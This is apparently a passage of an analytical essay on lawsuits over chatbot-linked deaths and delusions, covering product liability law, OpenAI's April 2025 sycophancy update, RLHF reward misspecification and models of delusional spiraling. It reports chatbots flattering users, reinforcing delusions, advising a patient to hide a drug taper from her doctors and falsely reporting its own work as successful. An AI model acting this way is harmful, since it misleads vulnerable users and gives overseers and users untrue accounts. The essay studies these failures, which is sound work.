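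Lines also alleges that OpenAI knew its features could be particularly harmful to people with mental illness and didn't warn them. The Mondaq lawyers expect companies to ask whether the risk was knowable at the time and whether a warning would have changed what the user did. A warning might have made Lines or his family more careful while he was well, but it seems unlikely to have had much effect once he thought he was Jesus.

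### Breaking the rules or having unsafe ones

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, and a design defect when the design itself is flawed. Similarly, a chatbot can depart from its developer's model specification, or it can follow a specification that is unsafe. The first failure is misalignment in the narrow sense, while the second is misalignment only in the wide sense. This comparison with product defects is an informal analogy and has no legal standing of its own.

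The analogy fails for liability because a cracked rung affects one buyer, while everyone who uses the same version of a model gets the same weights. If those weights tend to produce dangerous replies after a thousand messages, every copy has that tendency, even if the published rules forbid such replies. A claimant would probably call that a design defect as well.

The law may put unsafe rules and a model's failure to follow good rules in the same category, even though they need different repairs. A developer can rewrite an unsafe rule, but it is much harder to make a model follow a good rule that it keeps breaking.

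### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan's parents have made the specification itself part of their case. Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her she would lose her job, and she began to worry that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in interviews, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). In January she asked ChatGPT about reducing the dose.

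Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu allege that GPT-4o wrote their daughter a day-by-day schedule that took her off a drug in about 25 days, suggested that she hide the plan from her doctors, and praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed her falling drug levels. She died around 12 February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October for negligence, defective design and practising medicine without a licence. No court had ruled on their allegations when City News Service published *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026).

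New York Times reporters reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT and found that she expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times. ChatGPT reassured her in some of these exchanges. Brooks also kept asking for a reality check and getting reassurance, but Wan's fears were about her own symptoms, which she said resembled past seizures.

The parents' lawyers base their design argument on how OpenAI ranks its rules. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a rule that users can't override, but gives lower authority to its guidance against giving regulated medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed" and chose not to use it for prescriptions.

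The ranking is good evidence that OpenAI made a choice, but weaker evidence that a different choice would have saved Wan. The model might not have followed a firmer rule, especially after hundreds of thousands of messages. Firm rules may also be easier to apply to copyright, since software can compare a reply with a protected text but has no equivalent reference for bad medical advice.

A complete ban on prescription guidance would have drawbacks too. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and a strict enough ban could keep it from warning someone with epilepsy that stopping a drug without a doctor's help is dangerous. The parents would have a stronger case for a narrower restriction that would disadvantage very few users, such as a firm rule against helping a patient hide a change in medication from the prescriber.

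It isn't clear whether ChatGPT followed the rules in this case. If the weaker guidance still discouraged the model from planning someone's withdrawal from a drug, GPT-4o may have broken a rule that was also too weak, and both problems in the analogy would be present.

OpenAI called Wan's death "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said that she had used an older model that is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, about a day after she died. The company also said that newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent help. That claim could help her parents. GPT-5 had been out since August 2025, so if it would have handled Wan's questions better in January, OpenAI already had a safer alternative and was still offering her the older model.

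### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict product liability applies to products, and American courts have usually treated software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota Law School, says it is unclear whether courts will extend strict liability to language models.

The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented or imitated characters. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her design claim, arguing that its chatbot wasn't a product, but the court refused on 21 May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the court treated the app as a product where her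 claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The judge also wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court determined the chatbot was a product for the purposes of the claim, while the Mondaq lawyers write that the question remained open. The court let the claim go forward on the mother's allegations without testing them, and the parties settled before it reached the merits. A ruling from one federal trial court also doesn't bind other courts.

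The distinction between an app and the ideas in it is also hard to apply to a long conversation. Last June, a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube because there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed a young user regardless of its content. That makes sense for an endless feed, which could keep a teenager awake with videos of almost anything. But the harm in Lines's case came largely from what ChatGPT wrote. His lawyers would have to describe sycophancy as a design feature, and OpenAI could respond that they are objecting to the words.

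Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, which helps social media companies more than chatbot companies. Mondaq (2026) argues in a separate article that this defence fits a chatbot poorly because the model generates the text itself. It expects free speech to become the more important defence. Meta has said it expects to win on both grounds on appeal, so the social media precedent could be overturned.

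OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, it argued that ChatGPT was a service to which these liability laws don't apply, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). In its filings in the coordinated California proceeding, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", although the proceeding's official title is "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases".

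Judge Stephen Murphy created that proceeding on 3 February 2026 by coordinating twelve cases, including those of Brooks and the Raines. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and arguments that the cases share, but it does not decide who is right. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination trial judge could take over.

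OpenAI has made the same argument in Florida, where victims' families and survivors have sued over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. On 21 October, the company urged a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product (Field, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, according to a 25 November report, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). These cases concern violence against others, but a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could influence the psychosis and suicide cases.

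In October, the group Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits, including two in which people allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Some other claims may not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product, because a company can mislead people about a service just as easily. For example, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk.

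### The European rules

European Union legislators have already settled much of this question. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that this includes software supplied as a service over the internet. OpenAI's main argument in the United States would therefore probably fail in the EU.

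The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, as corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. The previous directive still governs older products, so the new one will do little for people harmed by GPT-4o. Courts may also have to decide when an update to a years-old chatbot counts as a new product.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is intended for. Compensation covers damage to psychological health, but only if the damage is medically recognised. Someone like Brooks could struggle to meet that requirement, since his therapist didn't consider him psychotic.

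The directive also makes it easier to sue over technology that outsiders can't inspect. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that they are likely, the court must presume them unless the company proves otherwise. But a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit that defence. A product also isn't defective merely because a better version exists, so Wan's parents couldn't win under these rules just by showing that GPT-5 was safer.

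How this works in practice will depend on national laws and courts. Ireland had published no draft of its law by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were also arguing in October over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, with one Green member saying that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in their house.

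### Did the chatbot cause the harm?

Causation matters much more to the product-defect case than to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a company usually isn't liable for an injury that would have happened without its product.

A claimant also has to link the injury to the defect, not just to the chatbot. Even if a jury accepted that talking to ChatGPT made Lines's mania worse, OpenAI could still argue that the memory feature made no difference, or that he would have found encouragement elsewhere. The Mondaq lawyers compare these disputes with those over tobacco and medicines, where evidence that a product raises a risk doesn't prove that it injured a particular person. They expect companies to point to existing illness, outside stresses and the users' own conduct.

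Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* objects more generally that suicide is a complex social problem, and criticises coverage that presents chatbots as "suicide machines". That is a good reason to distrust simple explanations of why someone died, but it doesn't rule out the companies' liability, because a death can have several causes and the law doesn't require a product to be the only one. An existing illness isn't a complete defence either, since a company can be liable for making it worse.

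Chat transcripts give these cases unusually detailed evidence. The lawyers in the Wan case can see what she asked and what ChatGPT answered, whereas nobody has a complete record of what a smoker was thinking with each cigarette. Researchers could also replay parts of a conversation with memory switched off, or with another model, to see whether the replies improve. That would show what the software would have written, but not what Wan would have done after reading it.

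Some claimants could also fail because they were not physically injured. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law requires a physical injury in product liability cases. In a state with that rule, a person who lost three weeks to a delusion but was physically unharmed might have no product liability claim.

### Could OpenAI have built something safer?

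Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in April 2025 that even developers can't explain in any detail why a generative AI system picks one word over another. National Law Review quotes this as a problem for claimants, who often have to describe a feasible alternative design. Although an engineer can show a jury where the switch goes in a space heater, nobody can point to the line of code that made ChatGPT flatter Brooks.

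This is a serious problem for claims about the model's character, such as that OpenAI should have made GPT-4o less sycophantic without making it worse at other things. It matters much less for safeguards outside the model. OpenAI didn't need to understand GPT-4o's weights to act on a classifier's warning, limit the length of a session or leave memory off by default. Another chatbot could also serve as the alternative. If a company's model encourages delusions far more often than a competitor's in the same test, the company will find it harder to argue that nothing better was possible.

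Courts may be poor at choosing among these options. Raine's parents asked for mandatory age checks, parental controls and automatic endings to conversations about self-harm or suicide methods. *For All Issues So Triable*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes these requests as amounting to public policy. A judge who ordered such changes would be deciding for millions of people based on one terrible case. But companies already make these decisions for the same people, and the lawsuits have at least made them explain their choices.

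Critics can also use the point about opacity against the companies, by arguing that a company shouldn't sell a product it can't control. The consumer group Public Citizen comes close to this position in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), where it argues that AI companions are "unsafe and defective", especially for children, because of their deceptive design and technological limitations.

A company doesn't always need to understand how a product works before selling it. Doctors reasonably gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see what it did. A chatbot company can similarly measure how often its model encourages a simulated user's delusions over hundreds of messages, and hold back a model that does it too often. The opacity of language models therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI for releasing the April 2025 update without a deployment test for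 sycophancy. But where the benefits are small and the users are young, as with companion characters for children, even a modest risk that the developer can't control may be reason enough not to sell the product.

The argument from lack of control also brings the product view much closer to the misalignment view. If ChatGPT is defective because OpenAI couldn't get the model to behave as intended, then Yudkowsky and Soares are right on that point, and a court that found for the claimant for that reason would be agreeing with them. A case in which OpenAI left out a safeguard it already had would be weak evidence about whether developers can control their models.

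## The case that training worked but aimed at the wrong thing

Yudkowsky and Soares take the psychosis cases as evidence that developers don't get what they train for. Raymond Douglas, a researcher at the ACS Research Group, thinks that in these cases they mostly did. In his July 2025 post, *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm*, he accepts that the harms could be called an alignment failure but argues that in an important sense they are a success. Developers used human feedback to make chatbots more enthusiastic and friendly, and it worked. He thinks the encouragement of delusions is a by-product.

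Douglas compares the appeal of these chatbots to that of addictive mobile games, hours of scrolling through bad news, and cults. People want these things in the sense that they keep going back to them. He also mentions that Elon Musk's company xAI instructed a companion bot to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", so explaining why that bot acted jealous doesn't require a theory of training.

He thinks today's chatbots are much closer to sharing human values than the AI that turns everything into paperclips in a well-known thought experiment. But they are so good at producing what people respond to that they amplify even a small difference between that and what is good for people. He calls the problem a microcosm because he expects many later problems with AI to be general versions of it. He makes an exception for a very capable system that schemes against its developers, which he thinks could take everyone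 by surprise.

### Goodhart's law

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people start optimising for it.

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his new mathematical theory, which contains a fatal error. Half the time, the model replies with something vague and polite. In 45 per cent of cases it finds the error and explains it kindly, and in the other 5 per cent it announces a breakthrough. Users would rate these replies 4, 7 and 9 out of 10, but their real value to the man is 3, 8 and 0. (All of these numbers are invented.)

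Now suppose that the software generates several replies and sends the one with the highest rating, which engineers call best-of-N sampling.

| Replies to choose from | Chance of sending the flattering reply | Average rating | Average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 14% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 92% | 8.8 | 0.6 |

Choosing from three replies helps the man, because it mostly replaces vague answers with corrections. With fifty, at least one reply will almost certainly be flattering, and a flattering reply is chosen whenever one appears. The average rating rises at every step, so a company that looked only at ratings would think the chatbot was still improving.

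### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented real example. The company published two post-mortems, on 29 April and 2 May. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score guiding reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory.

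Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 2 points above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 4 points above the correction. If the primary signal counts for 80 per cent of the total and the thumbs signal for the rest, the correction wins by 0.8 points. If the primary signal's share falls to 60 per cent, flattery wins by 0.4. Training then favours flattery, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

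OpenAI's tests didn't catch this. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off.

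For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times. Engineers had built many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. The standout came to be known as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

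The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, managers had a fairly specific warning and relied on the metrics instead. OpenAI says it launched because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

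The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples. When one person asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to Fortune, when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful".

Late on Sunday, OpenAI made a quick fix by changing the system prompt to discourage flattery, without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

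Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included that earlier version, known as GG. OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding.

Adam Raine died two weeks before the HH update came out, and Allan Brooks started asking about pi after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. HH therefore can't explain either case, and one bad update isn't enough to explain the harms in general.

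OpenAI's wider use of preference data is a better candidate. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, quoted in a blog post by ziyunli). Versions that relied heavily on this data didn't get noticeably better at science or reasoning in internal tests. But users liked GPT-4o so much that engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

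### Why ratings favour agreement

An early study by Mrinank Sharma and others found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for its source in existing preference data. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, and this held even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

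That finding left open whether training merely copies the raters' bias or makes it worse. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes it worse. In their idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

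For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 per cent of the time before this training, and agreeing always earns one point more than correcting it. After training, the model will agree about 40 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 83 per cent if β is 3. But if it had agreed only 0.1 per cent of the time before training, it would reach just 2 per cent, even with β at 3. Optimisation therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure. A stranger's unpublished theory may be that kind of subject, because no textbook refutes it.

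The reward gap comes from comparisons in which a rater sees an agreeing reply next to a correcting one. In the standard method, the learned reward reflects the log-odds of winning these comparisons, so raters who consistently reject the worst flattery can outweigh a mild preference for agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it 99 per cent of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is outrageous. The average log-odds of the agreeing reply winning are then slightly below zero, so gentle optimisation would make the model a little less sycophantic.

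Shapira and colleagues also tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and, for each, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Increasing N in best-of-N sampling made the chosen replies more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest.

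Preference training doesn't always produce flattery, since the reward models scored the truthful answer higher on most prompts. But the prompts were short quiz questions, and OpenAI's reward models might have scored the answers differently. We can't infer from these results how ChatGPT's training would affect its replies to a man in the third week of a delusion.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because he brings the same misconception to both. They haven't tested this, but OpenAI's thumbs signal comes from the same users who write the prompts. An outside rater might have marked down the replies that Brooks had good reason to like.

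*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Douglas, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe potential was most common for beliefs, but even that occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This is what we would expect if Douglas's argument is right, though people who leave feedback may be unusual, and a higher rate doesn't prove that the distortion is what they liked.

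It also casts doubt on OpenAI's proposed remedy. In its April post-mortem, the company said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with some bad advice. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had written or coached, and many of them regretted it, sometimes immediately. But in about 50 other cases, users had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories and many had acted on them, and most of those users still believed them. Brooks would probably have rated ChatGPT very highly if OpenAI had surveyed him after two weeks.

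Replacing the raters may not be enough either. Developers can instead use a model to rate replies against written rules, and Shapira and colleagues think their results support this approach. But Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored replies with more potential to distort above those with less.

Users hated the April update, which is odd if people reward flattery. An engineer whom Santa Clara University quotes said that people don't mind sycophantic AIs, but this one was bad at it and broke the illusion. A less cynical explanation is that a compliment is pleasant once and suspicious the tenth time in an hour, so someone could approve of each reply and still dislike the chatbot. Ratings of single replies can't capture that. Either way, the users who complained had noticed the flattery, but the people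 most at risk are those who believe it.

### What OpenAI intended

The people suing OpenAI say it designed ChatGPT to keep them talking. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of GPT-5, reproduced in the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that the April update had "unintentionally" made the model overly sycophantic. The company also points out that the Model Spec explicitly discourages such behaviour.

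A company can want people to come back often without wanting to flatter them, then choose the version that brings them back and never ask why it does. No public evidence shows that OpenAI set out to flatter anyone, but there is fairly good evidence that it cared about return visits. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, which was controversial among staff. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team.

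OpenAI hasn't said that it used return visits as a reward signal in training, but choosing which model to release can have a similar effect. A company that builds many versions of a model and releases the one that does best with users is doing best-of-N sampling on whole models instead of single replies. Even if every version was trained only to be honest and helpful, this choice would favour any that happened to be more flattering.

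Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. That is surely true of most people, which is why return visits are a tempting measure. The measure fails mainly for a small group of users whose heavy use looks like success.

OpenAI had some reason to know about that group. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the reporters that the harm to some users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 she had tested an earlier OpenAI model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI added one to its launch process.

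OpenAI's later conduct is harder to describe as an accident. In October 2025, when the safer GPT-5 was already the default, Turley told staff that the model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, Altman called for "better use of user signals". None of this shows that OpenAI wanted to bring the flattery back, but by then it knew from experience that chasing users' approval could produce it.

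Internal records could settle much of this. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions for AI companies, including whether they have compared how sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions affect retention or paid subscriptions, and whether the executives responsible for safety earn more when usage grows. If the records showed that OpenAI had tested flattery, found that it raised subscriptions, and then decided to keep it, the company's account would be much less credible.

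### A wrong target or a target wrongly learned

Alignment researchers distinguish two ways training can go wrong. In outer misalignment, training rewards something other than what the developer wants. In inner misalignment, training rewards the right thing, but the model learns something else that also scores well. A school has an outer problem if it wants pupils to learn but rewards them for attendance. If it rewards correct answers and a pupil memorises the answer key, the problem is closer to an inner one.

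How to classify ChatGPT's failure depends partly on what OpenAI wanted. If OpenAI wanted the honest behaviour described in the Model Spec and used thumbs-up ratings as a rough guide to it, the April update was outer misalignment. If it mainly wanted engagement, as the plaintiffs say, ChatGPT learned roughly what OpenAI wanted and would be aligned in the narrow sense but not in the wide one.

The failure would be inner misalignment only if training penalised encouraging a delusion and the model did it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation, in terms of brittle proxies, is of this kind. OpenAI could check by scoring ChatGPT's replies to Brooks with the reward signals it used to train that model. High scores would mean that the target was wrong. Low scores would be evidence of inner misalignment, though not conclusive. If training included no conversations that lasted for weeks, the model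 may never have been penalised for such replies, even if the reward signals would have given them low scores.

The public evidence on flattery favours the view that training aimed at the wrong thing. After OpenAI changed the rewards, the model became more flattering, and the company concluded that it had given user approval too much weight. The evidence is thinner for ChatGPT's false reports to Brooks that its attacks on encryption were working. A rater who can't check the code may well reward a confident report of success, in which case training aimed at the wrong thing here too. But the model might also have learned to report success where nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

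The distinction also affects the lawsuits. The tests for a design defect don't require a claimant to prove what the company intended, so OpenAI's "unintentionally" is no defence to that claim by itself. If the training target was wrong, the claimant can more easily describe a safer design by pointing to a different mix of rewards. OpenAI could reply that the version it went back to was also sycophantic, so the claimant would need to propose something better than the rollback. Inner misalignment would make a safer design harder to describe, since nobody could say which change to the training would have worked, and the claimant would have to rely on safeguards outside the model. Proof that OpenAI knowingly traded users' safety for engagement would matter most in a negligence claim.

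The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) compared the second post-mortem to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug". The comparison is fair to OpenAI's candour but could mislead readers about the cause, because in an outage software stops doing what its engineers built it to do, whereas here the training process raised the scores that OpenAI had designed it to raise.

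### Pressman's account

John David Pressman, who writes about the psychology of language models, agrees that RLHF makes models sycophantic and calls this a structural problem. But he doesn't think sycophancy from RLHF is enough to explain why people became entranced, or why so many of them were using ChatGPT in particular.

His explanation starts with the shock of talking to a chatbot. People hear that it only strings plausible words together, and then it appears to express feelings and to understand them. In at least three cases he knows of, the belief that there was nothing behind the words was a crucial part of why the chatbot affected someone so deeply. When users react with amazement, the model produces more of what amazed them.

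Pressman also thinks many users can't tell ChatGPT's real functions from text that imitates them. One person he spoke to thought OpenAI had removed a feature that gave a confidence estimate for each claim. The feature had never existed, and the model had probably been making up the numbers. ChatGPT's false claim that it had reported Brooks's conversation to OpenAI supports Pressman's view, since it was convincing enough that even Steven Adler checked.

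Pressman attributes ChatGPT's large share of the cases to its memory, which lets the model work convincing personal details into a delusion. Isolation makes things worse, since nobody else sees the conversation and says that it has gone wrong. He suggests honest warnings about what the models can simulate, ways for users to let others review their conversations, and asking people weeks or months later how they feel about advice they were given.

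Pressman's claim about memory is plausible, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Memory can't be necessary for a chatbot to encourage a delusion, since Claude and Gemini also encouraged Brooks's theory in the reporters' short test. ChatGPT had so many users that it would probably have produced the most cases even if it were no worse than its competitors. A company could test the claim by switching memory off for a random group of heavy users and comparing how often their conversations and those of other heavy users turn delusional.

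Pressman's account is compatible with Douglas's, since raters' tastes can explain why a model flatters, while memory, confusion and loneliness explain why some people are taken in. But most of what he adds concerns the product. OpenAI could change the memory setting or the warnings without changing the reward signals.

### How much a wrong target explains

If Douglas is right, the people who blame misalignment and those who blame the product are partly describing the same decision. OpenAI chose what to reward, and that was a product design choice. But finding a reward that reflects what is good for people, and not just what they respond to, is also one of the oldest problems in alignment. Showing that training aimed at the wrong thing therefore doesn't settle which side is right.

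If the training target was the problem, changing it should change the behaviour, and users may like the result less. Both happened with GPT-5. OpenAI trained it not to agree in examples that would normally lead to over-agreement, and reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent in tests designed to provoke them. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. Some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

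That is good evidence that much of the flattery came from what OpenAI rewarded, but it is less useful for explaining safeguard erosion. If raters consistently preferred agreement, the model would be too agreeable from the first message. That preference can't explain why a chatbot gives a crisis line at the start of a conversation and a dangerous answer much later. Nina Vasan, the Stanford psychiatrist who had read Brooks's chats, led a lab that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. She praised GPT-5's advice on particular conditions but said it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

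## How much agreement it takes to reinforce a delusion

Allan Brooks spent three weeks convinced of a discovery that Gemini dismissed in a single reply. A chatbot with only a slight tendency to agree might be able to reinforce a delusion like this if that tendency affects hundreds of its replies to the same person. If so, the severity of the harm is a poor guide to how serious the model's flaw is.

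In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to test whether a flattering chatbot could make an imaginary user nearly certain of something false even if she reasoned perfectly.

### One round of conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe. They are, but she starts out undecided, at 50 per cent. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

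1. The user states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, such as the day's news stories. Because vaccines are safe, each story has a 3 in 5 chance of being reassuring and a 2 in 5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
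3. The bot reports one story. With probability π it is sycophantic, and gives whatever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, inventing one if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two stories at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

π is the bot's rate of sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found rates of roughly 50 to 70 per cent for several leading models.

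Suppose the user says she is worried. Both of the day's stories are reassuring, but the bot is being sycophantic and invents an alarming one. She thinks the bot is impartial, so she reasons that she would hear an alarming story 60 per cent of the time if vaccines were dangerous and 40 per cent of the time if they were safe. Her new belief that they are dangerous is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

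One invented story has raised her confidence only from 50 to 60 per cent. A second would raise it to 69 per cent, and it would pass 99 per cent once alarming reports outnumbered reassuring ones by 12.

But at 60 per cent she is also more likely to voice worry in the next round, which gives the bot more worry to agree with. If π is 0.5, the next report is now as likely to be alarming as reassuring. Above 60 per cent, alarming reports are more likely, and the conversation tends to push her further from the truth. The threshold is higher for a less sycophantic bot. If π is 0.2, she has to be 90 per cent sure of the falsehood to reach it.

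Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user becomes at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood at any point within 100 rounds. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot (π = 0), but significantly more common even when π was 0.1. When π was 1, they happened in half of the conversations, because the bot's reports then didn't depend on the facts at all.

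With these settings and no limit on the number of rounds, her chance of ever reaching 99 per cent is about 0.8 per cent with an impartial bot, 3 per cent when π is 0.1, and 31 per cent when π is 0.5. Stopping after 100 rounds lowers each figure somewhat.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made up reports at random, whatever the user had said, to separate the effect of flattery from the effect of falsehood alone. This bot misled the user less often than the sycophantic bot did at every value of π above zero.

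The sycophantic bot does not aim to convince her that vaccines are dangerous. If she happens to say early on that she trusts vaccines, it will probably make her very sure of the truth, which is that they are safe.

### A truthful bot and a warned user

Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first is a bot that never states a falsehood but can still skew what the user hears by choosing which truth to report. When the user is worried, this bot can tell her an alarming story whenever at least one of the two true stories it can choose from is alarming, which happens 64 per cent of the time. An impartial bot would tell her an alarming story 40 per cent of the time.

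This remedy helps, because with π at 0.5 she now has to be about 92 per cent sure of the falsehood before the reports start to support it. But even at a π of 0.1, spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

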